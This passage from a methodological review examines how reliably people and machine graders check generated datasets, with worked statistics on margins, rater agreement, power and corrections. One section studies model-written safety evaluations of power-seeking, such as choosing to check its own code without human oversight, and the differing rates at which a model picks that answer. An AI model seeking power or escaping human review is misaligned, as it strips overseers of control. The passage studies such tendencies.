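examples. If the raters always agree, this is simply *n*, because the extra readings add nothing. If their verdicts are unrelated, it is *n* × *k*, but then the verdicts are worthless as evidence of correctness.

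| Check | Examples | Readings of each | Kappa | Equivalent examples read once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, clarity | 3,000 | 3 | about 0.48 | about 4,600 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *CFBench* | 100 | 3 | not reported | 100 to 300 |
| He and colleagues | 100 | 2 | 0.79 | about 112 |
| Zhao and colleagues, each test set | probably 50 | 5 | 0.73 to 0.86 | about 56 to 64 |

The figures in the last row are approximate because it is unclear how the researchers calculated kappa. Even so, 250 verdicts on each question seem to have given about as much precision as 60 examples read once each.

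Suppose a developer can collect at most 300 readings and expects to accept about 90% of the examples. Reading 300 examples once gives a margin of error of 3.4 points. Reading 100 examples three times, with a kappa of 0.8, gives a margin of 5.5 points. The first design is more precise but provides no information about the rater's mistakes. A compromise is to have one person read 250 examples, for a margin of 3.7 points, and a second person reread 50 of them.

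Those 50 could be chosen to include more of the examples the first rater rejected. If the first rater rejects 25 of the 250, a random 50 will include only about five of them, too few to show whether the raters agree about bad examples. The second rater could instead read all 25 and a random 25 of the accepted examples, without knowing which is which. The developer would then have to give each accepted example nine times the weight of a rejected one, because the 25 accepted examples were drawn from 225.

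### Questions that look sound one at a time

All of these checks ask people to judge examples separately. This can miss problems even when the individual examples seem acceptable, as a well-known set of mostly machine-written test questions shows. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) included 24,500 multiple-choice questions about risky tendencies in AI systems. People wrote about a third of them. Language models wrote the rest, and paid online workers checked a sample.

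One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without a person also checking it. The answer choices are that human input is crucial or that the model should start right away. Choosing the second counts as a sign of seeking power. A crowdworker can judge whether the question is relevant and whether the answer key is right.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, written by participants in a 2024 research training programme, compares human-written and machine-written questions in 16 categories. If both sets measured the same tendency equally well, a model should have scored about the same on both. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions on power-seeking and 88% of the machine-written ones. That was the largest gap. The average gap across all categories was 23 points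 for Haiku and 14 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The researchers ran the questions four times and found a statistically significant difference in 14 of the 16 categories. Repeating the same questions shows that the difference is not due to randomness in the model's answers, but it does not account for how a different selection of questions could have changed the scores. With about 1,500 questions in an average category, this hardly matters for a gap of 63 points, but it could matter for the smallest gaps.

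The gap seems to come partly from the questions' topics. The researchers narrowed the gap to two or three points by generating new questions with a more recent model, but only after telling it to cover topics extracted from the human-written questions. Because they changed both the model and the topics, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

People reading one question at a time would probably not have noticed the difference. Even the researchers found it hard to tell whether a person or a model had written a randomly chosen question. But when they converted the power-seeking questions into numerical representations of their meaning, a linear boundary separated the human-written from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. A crowdworker could correctly approve nearly every question without being able to tell that the set as a whole leaned towards certain topics or phrasings.

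The human-written questions were also an unreliable standard. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports problems in both sets, including missing questions, missing answer choices and wrong answer keys. A language model graded the machine-written questions higher on average, at 8.1 out of ten against 7.2 for the human-written ones. The gap in Haiku's answers shows that the two sets measure different things, but not which is more accurate. In an earlier student project, *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, Dev raised similar concerns about formatting, invented content and distinctive style, and warned that such faults could lead a laboratory to release an unsafe model by mistake.

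### What papers report about their raters

Many of the difficulties so far come from missing details, a problem that also affects other human evaluations of machine-written text. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations of generated language and found more than 200 different terms for the qualities that people had judged. They concluded that there is a "pervasive lack of clarity in reports" and called for standard methods and terms.

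Checks of generated datasets also measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In *CoreEval*, "accuracy" means that the label matches the text, and a separate score covers whether the facts are right. Wang and colleagues asked whether an output was "correct and acceptable", which combines the two. The *CFBench* inspectors reported a "high-quality rate".

All seven dataset checks, the five described in this section and the two from 2022, give a sample size, although the one in *CoreEval* is ambiguous. Every paper except Honovich and colleagues' states how many people did the rating. Only three report any measure of agreement for the checked sample, and one of those measures does not correct for chance. Seven papers are far too few to estimate how common these omissions are, but they include some of the more careful checks, since five used several raters.

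One attempted remedy is *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording the details of a single human evaluation. It uses multiple-choice questions where possible so that readers can compare experiments. Several questions, including those on how the researchers collected people's responses, are based on the work of Howcroft and colleagues. Such a form would probably have exposed the conflict between the two rating scales in *CoreEval*, because someone would have had to enter the scale that the raters actually used.

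Missing details also make an evaluation hard to repeat. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers on this problem by Belz and colleagues. One title lists "missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws" and refers to the impossibility of assessing whether earlier evaluations were reproducible. The other describes a "reproducibility crisis" in human evaluation.

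### Repeating a check

The ReproHum project organises repeats of published human evaluations in language research. One of these, *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), partly repeated a 2020 evaluation of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 inputs, raters ranked a reference explanation and explanations from two different models by how well they covered the relevant points. The results differed slightly from the originals but supported the same main conclusions.

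This is encouraging, but a ranking is easier to reproduce than a correctness rate. If the new raters are uniformly stricter than the old ones, the order of the three explanations stays the same, but the percentage marked correct in a hand check would fall. Reproducing a ranking is therefore only weak evidence that a second team would also find 54% of a dataset correct.

Loakman and Lin also had instructions from the original authors to follow and raw results to reanalyse, which a reader of the original paper would lack. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeats an evaluation of a program that detects translation errors, likewise acknowledges help from two researchers. Repeats of this kind may be more common for studies whose authors keep good records and respond to questions, so they could succeed more often than repeats of human evaluations in general.

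A second team can repeat a check of generated data by rereading the original examples, so that any difference in the results comes from the raters, or by drawing a new random sample, which adds sampling error. In Wang and colleagues' check, the rater accepted 54% of 200 examples. If a second team drew a new 200 and judged them by exactly the same standard, the two rates would still differ by up to 9.8 points in 95% of cases, so a second rate of 46% would be no reason to doubt the first rater.

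Having both teams rate the same 200 examples is a better test of the raters than giving each team a separate sample. With a kappa of 0.75, the figure for acceptable responses in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, the teams would disagree on about 25 examples. If either team were equally likely to be the stricter one in each disagreement, their two rates would usually be within five percentage points of each other. A fall from 54% to 46% would then suggest that the second team was stricter overall. The teams could also go back to the disputed examples and find out why they disagreed.

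To make this possible, a developer only has to publish the row numbers of the checked examples and each rater's verdicts. For a check of 200 examples by two people, the file would have 200 lines.

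## Comparisons between generating models

Developers also use hand checks to choose which model should generate their data. The choice depends on the difference between two correctness rates, which is less certain than either rate alone.

### Three small models in REFINE-AF

In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested whether small open models could replace GPT-3 in the Self-Instruct method. They used Mistral 7B and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 2. Each model started from the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks and wrote 15,000 instructions. Before the models wrote inputs and outputs, the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce text that earns a higher score. The score combined automatic ratings of qualities such as naturalness and coherence, and included no separate check that answers were correct.

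They then drew 100 instructions from each model's data, with one instance of each. "An expert annotator (including one of the authors of this work)" judged them on Wang and colleagues' three questions. This wording probably means one author did all the rating.

| | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instruction | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Suitable input | 81% | 83% | 76% |
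| Correct output | 58% | 65% | 64% |
| All three (possible range) | 29% to 58% | 42% to 65% | 35% to 64% |

The paper does not report an all-fields rate, so the last row gives the lowest and highest values consistent with the other rows. For LLaMA 2 7B, the rate is 29% if no example had more than one fault, and 58% if every example with a bad instruction or input also had a bad output. The three ranges overlap so much that any of the models could have the highest rate.

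Roy and colleagues also generated data with the same three models using the ordinary Self-Instruct method, but they do not report checking that data by hand. Their hand check therefore cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the data more correct.

### The margin on a difference

LLaMA 2 13B had 65% correct outputs and LLaMA 2 7B had 58%. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, a developer adds the variances of the two rates and takes the square root:

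standard error of the difference = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With 100 examples from each model, the standard error of the difference is √(0.58 × 0.42/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100), or 6.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 13B model's lead runs from −6.5 to 20.5 points, which includes zero.

Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap, as people sometimes do, is too strict a test. The separate margins here are 9.7 and 9.3 points, so the intervals would overlap until the gap reached 19 points, but a gap of 13.5 is enough for the interval for the difference to exclude zero.

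The next table gives every pairwise gap in percentage points, with its margin in brackets.

| | 7B and 13B | 7B and Mistral | 13B and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instruction | 4 (7.5) | 5 (7.3) | 1 (6.3) |
| Suitable input | 2 (10.6) | 5 (11.4) | 7 (11.1) |
| Correct output | 7 (13.5) | 6 (13.5) | 1 (13.3) |

No gap exceeds its margin, so the check does not show that any of these models is better than another on any question. It also does not show that they are equally good, because the sample was too small to reliably detect a moderate difference. If the true rates were 58% and 65%, a comparison with 100 examples from each model would have a power, or chance of detecting the difference, of less than 20%.

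Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of examples needed from each model is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / gap²

The 0.84 is used because 80% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.84 standard errors above its mean. To detect a difference between 58% and 65%, the formula gives about 750 examples from each model, or 1,500 in all. With 100 examples from each, the comparison has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 18 points, such as 58% against 76%.

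Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the gap between models. With 100 examples per model, an observed gap must be about 13.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is seven points, any study of this size that finds the better model significantly ahead will report nearly twice the true gap or more.

### Differences that the totals hide

The rates for suitable inputs are the hardest to compare, because the models left the input empty at different rates. About 57% of the instances from LLaMA 2 7B had no input, compared with 43% from LLaMA 2 13B and 59% from Mistral 7B. If the samples had the same shares of empty inputs and the rater accepted all of them, the rates for inputs that the models wrote would be about 56%, 70% and 42%, respectively.

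On that assumption, LLaMA 2 13B leads Mistral by 28 points, plus or minus about 19. This lead is only a reason to check further, since the rater probably rejected some empty inputs and nobody planned the comparison in advance. Roy and colleagues could settle the question by counting the two kinds of input separately in the examples they have already checked.

Rater error affects a gap differently from a single rate. If the rater has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, then

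observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A rater with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would shrink a true gap of seven points to just over five. Detecting the smaller gap would take nearly 1.8 times as many examples.

The rater may also find one model's mistakes harder to spot. Suppose that two models both have 58% correct outputs, and the rater wrongly rejects 5% of each model's correct outputs. If the rater catches 80% of the first model's errors but only 70% of the second's more fluent errors, the reported rates would be 63.5% and 67.7%, a gap of about four points between equally accurate models. Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate generators tended to write more convincing errors, so hand checks may exaggerate a stronger model's lead.

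### Equal rates from different projects

LLaMA 2 7B has a reported rate of 58% correct outputs, the same as Wang and colleagues found for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters to LLaMA's 7 billion. But with samples of 100 and 200, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so either model could be well ahead even if everything else were equal.

The studies differed in other ways too, including their raters. Roy and colleagues replaced the prompt for writing instructions with the longer one used for Alpaca, which specifies instructions of one or two sentences and rules out tasks that a language model cannot do, such as setting a reminder. This could raise the correctness rate by making the tasks easier. The LLaMA model was also changed by reinforcement learning before it wrote its answers, whereas Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 unmodified and applied their own filters to its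 instances.

Some of these differences probably favoured LLaMA, and others may have favoured GPT-3. Neither paper gives enough information to separate their effects, so the matching figures are not evidence of equal quality.

### Checking facts with a search engine

In *DoG-Instruct*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared finished datasets. They trained a LLaMA 2 model to turn human-written documents into instructions and responses, hoping that the documents would keep the responses accurate. They then checked 50 examples from their dataset and 50 from each of five others. The annotator had to look up evidence with a search engine, and the 300 examples took about eight hours, or just over a minute and a half each.

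| Dataset | Response follows the instruction | Response contains factual errors | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | 94% | 22% | 92% |
| Evol-Instruct | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-4 examples used to train the LLaMA model | 92% | 20% | 94% |
| LongForm | 76% | 14% | 84% |
| Humpback (unofficial copy) | 48% | 12% | 62% |
| DoG-Instruct | 96% | 12% | 96% |

The data looks much worse when raters look up the facts. In Alpaca-GPT-4, whose responses come from GPT-4, 94% of responses followed the instruction but 22% contained a factual error, so between 72% and 78% followed the instruction without a factual error. A rater who relied on memory would probably have missed some of these errors and reported a rate closer to 94%.

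Chen and colleagues conclude that using human-written documents reduces factual errors. The idea is plausible, but the check only weakly supports it. The largest gap is between Alpaca-GPT-4, with errors in 11 of 50 examples, and DoG-Instruct and Humpback, with errors in six of 50 each. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 15. The difference is also within the margin of error when the datasets are pooled. The three that draw on documents had errors in 19 of 150 examples (12.7%), while Alpaca-GPT-4 and Evol-Instruct had them in 20 of 100, a difference of 7.3 points with a margin of 9.5.

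Its results on following instructions are much clearer. DoG-Instruct leads LongForm by 20 points, with a margin of error of 13, and Humpback by 48. These differences are between whole pipelines, though. LongForm and Humpback use passages of existing text as responses, so their lower rates may be weak evidence about the models that wrote the instructions.

### Comparing generators by the models they train

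A developer can also change only the generator in a pipeline and see how well another model performs after training on the data. Honovich and colleagues did this with the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples from each combination and tested it on a collection of language tasks. The scores measure how much of the wording matches a reference answer and are averaged over three random seeds.

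| Instructions and inputs from | Outputs from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

Changing the model that wrote the instructions and inputs lowered the score by only 4.5 points, while also changing the model that wrote the outputs lowered it by another 40. Honovich and colleagues read GPT-3's outputs and found that many started with the correct answer, then continued with repetition or irrelevant text. GPT-3 therefore got more right than its score of 4.1 suggests. Cutting each output off after the answer might have recovered much of the loss, but they did not test this.

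The 4.5-point drop is also no larger than the effect of some changes to the prompt. In a separate test, text-davinci-002 received five different sets of three worked examples. Four of the sets led to scores between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth to 41.9. If a comparison uses a single prompt for each generator, an unlucky choice of examples could easily make a model look weaker than it is.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, ran a much larger comparison, which they named AgoraBench. Six models each generated 10,000 examples in nine settings, using the same prompts and seed data. The settings combined three subjects (mathematics, code and general instructions) with three jobs: writing new examples, answering existing instructions, and improving existing examples. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset without filtering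 it. They then measured how far the training closed the gap between this base model and the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions:

gap recovered = (score after training − base score) / (Meta's tuned score − base score) × 100%

| Generator | New examples | Answers | Improvements | Average score on solving problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 35.2% | 6.7% | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 75.4 |
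| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1% | 28.8% | 17.9% | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.1% | 24.0% | −0.2% | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.9% | 21.5% | −4.1% | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 50.2 |

GPT-4o did best at writing new examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at improving existing ones. When the models wrote new coding examples, those from Llama 3.1 8B recovered 55.7% of the gap, compared with 12.6% for those from Llama 3.1 405B, even though the 405B model is much better at solving coding problems.

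Kim and colleagues conclude that skill at solving problems does not strongly predict skill at generating data. Across the 54 results, problem-solving skill explained less than a tenth of the variation in data-generating skill. The overall averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only six models. The correlation between the published averages is about 0.5, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, which is compatible with no relationship or a very strong one.

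They also had language models rate the quality of the answers and the difficulty of the instructions, and measured how varied the examples were. Together, these and similar measures accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap recovered, so even measuring correctness perfectly might leave much of the difference between generators unexplained. The paper also gives a figure of 93.4%, but that seems to describe how well five summary measures represent the full set, not how well they predict the benefit of training.

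Comparisons with newer models have also found differences. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7, while one trained on documents that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the same template scored 38.4 (p < 0.001). The paper suggests that Haiku did worse because its developer optimised it for speed. This explanation is doubtful because Google also sells Flash-Lite as a fast, cheap model. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) found GPT-4o mini more cost-effective than GPT-4o for writing test questions, so price is not a reliable guide either.

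*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Qwen3-Next-80B to test its pipeline rather than to rank the two models. With the new generator, the full pipeline still produced better training data than simpler versions of it.

### How far the rates have risen

Most human checks of newer generators cover test questions. In *YourBench* (2025), 26 models wrote questions about the same collection of recent documents. Three annotators judged each of 2,000 questions, and a question passed if a majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the document. On average, about 85% passed, with 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini and 81% for Qwen2.5 32B.

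If each model contributed an equal share, each rate is based on only about 77 questions. The 15-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points, but o3 mini had the highest rate of the 26 models. Even if every model's true rate were 85%, the highest measured rate would probably be about 93% by chance in samples of this size. The real gap between o3 mini and a typical model is therefore likely to be smaller than the measured one.

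Agreement between the annotators was also weaker than the paper suggests. The reported Gwet's AC1 of 0.71, combined with a majority-vote pass rate of 85%, implies a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.2 to 0.5. The questions from o3 mini were the least varied, and those from Qwen2.5 32B were the most. A model can have a high validity rate by producing routine questions. But DeepSeek V3 scored 90% for validity and almost as high as Qwen for variety, so high validity does not require low variety.

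*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models from 2025 write questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and people's beliefs and intentions. Two raters checked about 25 questions from each model for fatal flaws. They flagged two from Llama 4 Maverick, two from Qwen3-Next-80B, one from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from the other three. These counts are too small to rank the models. If two equally good models wrote 25 questions each and two of the 50 were flawed, both flawed questions would come from the same model about half the time.

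The raters agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions that both had labelled, so they disagreed on four. Only five questions had a flag from either rater, so just one had a flag from both. The overall rate of fatal flaws is 3.4% if one flag is enough and 0.7% if both raters must agree.

Automatic checks on all 16,669 questions did show differences between the models. They excluded 3.5% of the questions from GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those from Qwen3-Next-80B, a gap too large to be due to chance. A hand check could detect a gap of that size with about 110 questions from each model. The exclusion rate also varied greatly by task. For Llama 4 Maverick, the checks excluded 6.4% of computer science questions in English but 23.9% in Chinese. These percentages are not rates of wrong answers, because the checks also excluded questions for reasons such as formatting.

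In *EvolMem* (2026), a test of memory across long conversations, three annotators checked 50 machine-written question-and-answer pairs. They found 95.33% valid and all agreed on 88%. If 95.33% is a share of all 150 verdicts, there were seven rejections across six pairs. A majority vote would then pass 98% of the pairs, and requiring all three annotators to accept a pair would pass 88%.

The ranking of the tested models still depended heavily on which model generated the questions. The ranking based only on DeepSeek-V3.2's questions had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall ranking, while the one based only on GPT-4.1's questions had a correlation of 0.05. The correlation for DeepSeek is high partly because its questions are also part of the overall set. But the low correlation for GPT-4.1 suggests that two generators can both write valid questions and still produce very different tests.

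| Check | Generators | What the raters judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3 | Correct output, varied tasks | 58% |
| Roy and colleagues | LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B | Correct output, varied tasks | 58% to 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 (Alpaca-GPT-4) | Follows the instruction, no factual error | 72% to 78% |
| *YourBench* | 26 models | Clear question, answerable from a document | about 85% |
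| *EvolMem* | Several, including GPT-4.1 | Answer consistent with a conversation | about 95% |
| Zheng and colleagues, *BenchBench* | Six models from 2025 | No fatal flaw in a test question | about 97% |

Reported correctness has risen from a little over half to between 85% and 97%, but the tasks have also changed. The highest figures are for test questions, often with a source text that the rater can consult. None of the newer human checks applies Wang and colleagues' standard to a current model's outputs on varied tasks that it invented. Generators have almost certainly improved at inventing and completing such tasks too, but these figures do not measure by how much.

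### A fair comparison

To compare how well two models answer instructions, a developer should give both the same instructions and inputs. If each model answers only the instructions it wrote, the one that writes easier tasks will look more accurate. The shared set should include equal numbers of tasks from each model or come from another source. Raters should see the answers in random order, without the models' names or any formatting that could identify them.

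Using the same instructions for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Instructions that are easy or hard for every model don't help to tell two models apart, so McNemar's test uses only those on which exactly one model was correct. If the models are equally accurate, each of these instructions is equally likely to favour either model.

Suppose a rater judges two models' answers to the same 200 instructions.

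| | Model B correct | Model B incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model A correct | 105 | 25 |
| Model A incorrect | 11 | 59 |

Model A is correct on 130 instructions (65%) and model B on 116 (58%), the same rates as for the two LLaMA models. On 36 instructions only one model is correct, A on 25 and B on 11. A fair coin tossed 36 times would give a split at least that uneven about 2.9% of the time, so this is reasonably good evidence that A is better. For larger samples, a quick approximation is to square the difference between these last two counts and divide by their sum. The result here is (25 − 11)²/36, or 5.4, which is significant at the 5% level because it is above 3.84.

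The paired standard error is √(25 + 11 − (25 − 11)²/200)/200, or about 3 points. A therefore leads by 7 points, with a margin of error of 5.8 points. If the same rates had come from a separate set of 200 instructions for each model, the margin would have been 9.5 points and the result would have been inconclusive.

Pairing also reduces the reading needed. If *d* is the share of instructions on which exactly one model is correct, the number of instructions for 80% power is roughly

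*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *d* − gap² ) / gap²

With *d* at 18%, as in the table, detecting a seven-point gap requires about 280 instructions, or 560 answers, compared with 1,500 answers for separate samples. The saving disappears if the models' mistakes are unrelated, because *d* then rises to about 48% and the comparison requires about 750 instructions, or 1,500 answers.

Some existing studies could use this test without collecting more data. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) compared three models at converting 103 samples of written reasoning into a format that a program can check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, converting 71 of the 103 (68.9%) perfectly. If all three models worked on the same samples, the researchers would only need to count, for each pair of models, the samples on which exactly one of the two succeeded.

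Comparing three models in pairs takes three tests, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and requires about a third more examples.

Pairing works less well for comparing how models write instructions, because each model writes different ones. The developer can still give every model the same seeds and prompts, draw a separate random sample from each model's output, and use the two-sample formula. Honovich and colleagues found that one set of worked examples could lower the result by five points, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with several sets.

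## Machine graders and how a small human sample can correct them

Detecting a seven-point gap between two generators can take 1,500 human verdicts, more than most projects collect. A machine grader can judge that many examples, or the whole dataset, cheaply. Some developers replace the human check with the grader and report the share of examples it accepts. Others keep a small human check, measure how far the grader's verdicts differ from the human ones, and use the result to correct its verdicts on the rest of the data.

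### A grader in place of a person

In *Ada-Instruct*, Cui and Wang (2023) used ChatGPT instead of human raters to check generated instructions. They trained open models on ten examples of a task to write more instructions of the same kind, then sampled 200 generated instructions for each of two tasks: short Python programming problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. ChatGPT answered yes or no on whether each instruction was "coherent and logically sound". As a baseline, it also judged real items from the datasets that the generated instructions imitated.

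ChatGPT accepted 80.5% of the generated programming items and 93.0% of the real ones. It accepted 62.0% of the generated commonsense questions and 65.0% of the real ones. Cui and Wang divide the rate for generated items by the rate for real ones, which gives 86.6% for programming and 95.4% for commonsense, and conclude that the generated instructions are comparable in quality to real ones.

The real items are more useful as a test of the grader. If nearly all of them are sound, ChatGPT's sensitivity was about 93% for programming but only 65% for commonsense questions. Without the real items for comparison, a developer might have concluded that 38% of the generated commonsense questions were faulty, but the grader rejected almost as large a share of the published ones.

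The baseline does not measure specificity, because it includes no items known to be bad. If ChatGPT's specificity on commonsense questions was 90%, then accepting 62% would mean that about 95% of the generated questions were sound. If its specificity was 40%, only about 40% were. The ratio of 95.4% cannot distinguish these cases, since a grader that accepted questions at random 65% of the time would give a ratio near 100% for any set of questions. Cui and Wang could have measured specificity by adding some deliberately broken questions.

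### Agreement with people

Developers often justify replacing human graders with a machine by showing that the two agree. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a huge collection of web pages with machine-written labels and includes an unusually direct comparison of human and machine labelling. Six people labelled 1,150 pages, three people to a page, for subject, type of document, depth of reasoning and level of education. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, labelled the same pages.

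Averaged over the four questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.38 to 0.54 between two people, 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a model, and 0.81 between the two models. Each of the six people agreed more with either model than with any other person. Essential AI cites this result to justify measuring other graders against language models rather than people.

One reading is that the models are better raters. If everyone is looking for the same right answer but people make more random mistakes than models do, each person will agree most with the raters who make the fewest. A rough calculation supports this. When raters make mistakes independently, the kappa between two of them is approximately the product of their individual agreements with the right answer. The average of 0.46 between people then implies about 0.68 for each person, and the average of 0.64 between a person and a model implies about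 0.94 for each model. Two such models should agree with each other at about 0.89. The actual figure is slightly lower, so there is no sign that the models agree only because they share errors that people don't make.

Alternatively, the models may be good at giving the typical answer, which may be wrong. If people and models all tend to rate a page as advanced because it is full of technical terms, the calculation counts that habit as part of the right answer. The low agreement between people could also mean they had too little training or took too little care, which would make them an easy standard to beat.

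The first reading seems reasonable for labels such as a page's subject, where the typical answer is usually good enough, but it is much less safe for correctness. The six people did not assess the collection's label for technical correctness, and the models agreed least on it. DeepSeek-V3's average kappa with two reference models was 0.60 on that label, compared with 0.80 across all twelve labels.

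### Adding the human sample to the grader's verdicts

A developer does not have to choose between a small human sample and a large machine-graded one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them with a method closely related to one long used in survey sampling. For a correctness rate, it is

estimate = grader's acceptance rate on the whole dataset + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the hand-checked examples

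where each verdict is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The grader's rate on the whole dataset equals the rate a person would have reported plus the grader's average error. The hand-checked examples give an estimate of that average error, and the formula removes it. This works for any grader, however bad, although a bad one makes the result less precise.

Suppose a rater accepts 108 of 200 examples, or 54%. The grader also accepts 108 of them, but it disagrees with the rater on 20, ten in each direction. It accepts 57% of the whole dataset. The average difference between the grader and the rater on the sample is zero, so the estimate for the dataset stays at 57%. This is higher than the rater's 54% because the grader accepted a larger share of the dataset than of the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of good examples.

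The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the grader's verdicts / *N*

where *n* is the number of hand-checked examples and *N* the number that only the grader has judged. The second term almost disappears when *N* is very large. The difference is 0 for 90% of the examples, 1 for 5% and −1 for 5%. Its average is zero and its average square is 0.10, so its variance is 0.10. The variance of the human verdicts themselves is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25.

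The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.10/200), or 4.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for the human sample alone. Without the grader, the rater would have to read about 500 examples to get the same margin. The margin also depends on how many examples the grader judges, and is 5.4 points if it judges only another 1,000.

The benefit depends on the correctness rate. If the rater accepts 90% of the examples, the variance of the human verdicts is only 0.09. Correcting a grader that still disagrees with the rater on 10% of examples, evenly in both directions, then gives a slightly less precise estimate than using the human verdicts alone. When the rater and the grader accept the same share of examples, the method helps only if the kappa between them is above 0.5.

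*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the grader a weight, which the method chooses from the data:

estimate = human acceptance rate on the sample + weight × (grader's rate on the whole dataset − grader's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. If the rater and the grader accept the same share of examples, the best weight for a very large dataset equals kappa, and *n* human labels give the same precision as *n*/(1 − kappa²) labels would without the grader. The table shows the margins in percentage points for 200 human labels and a grader that disagrees with the rater on 10% of examples.

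| Rater accepts | Kappa | Human labels alone | Original method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.80 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

At an acceptance rate of 90%, the weighted method gives 200 human labels the precision of only about 250. They would match the precision of 500 only if the grader disagreed with the rater on no more than about 4% of examples. Recent projects often report acceptance rates of 90% or more, so a grader would have to be very accurate to save them much reading.

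### How the correction fails

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the hand-checked examples and the rest come independently from the same distribution. A random sample satisfies this assumption, but a convenience sample may not. Suppose half of a dataset's examples have an input, and the grader's acceptance rate is higher than the rater's by 5 points for examples without an input and by 25 points for those with one. The grader's rate is then 15 points too high overall. If the rater reads only examples without an input, the correction removes 5 points and leaves the estimate 10 points too high, an error that the confidence interval does not reflect.

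They also assume that the grader is independent of the data. If a developer rewrites the grader's prompt until it agrees with the 200 human verdicts, the grader will disagree with humans less often on those 200 items than on the rest. The simplest solution is to tune the grader on some of the human labels and estimate its error on the others, but this leaves fewer labels for each job. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to avoid this when the developer is training a grader. Zrnic and Candès train several versions, each without one part of the labelled data, and measure each version's errors on the part it has not seen. They found this consistently more powerful than setting aside a fraction of the labels for training.

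The correction does not remove errors that the grader shares with the rater. If both accept the same wrong answer, the difference between their verdicts is zero, so the answer still counts as correct. The method therefore estimates the share of answers that this rater would accept after reading the entire dataset.

### How to report a machine-graded rate

The rater-bias formula also applies to a machine grader, with human verdicts treated as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using it to correct the raw rate and reporting an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the graded set and the human labels. They simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on 1,000 examples, plus 200 with human labels. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where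 the grader's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

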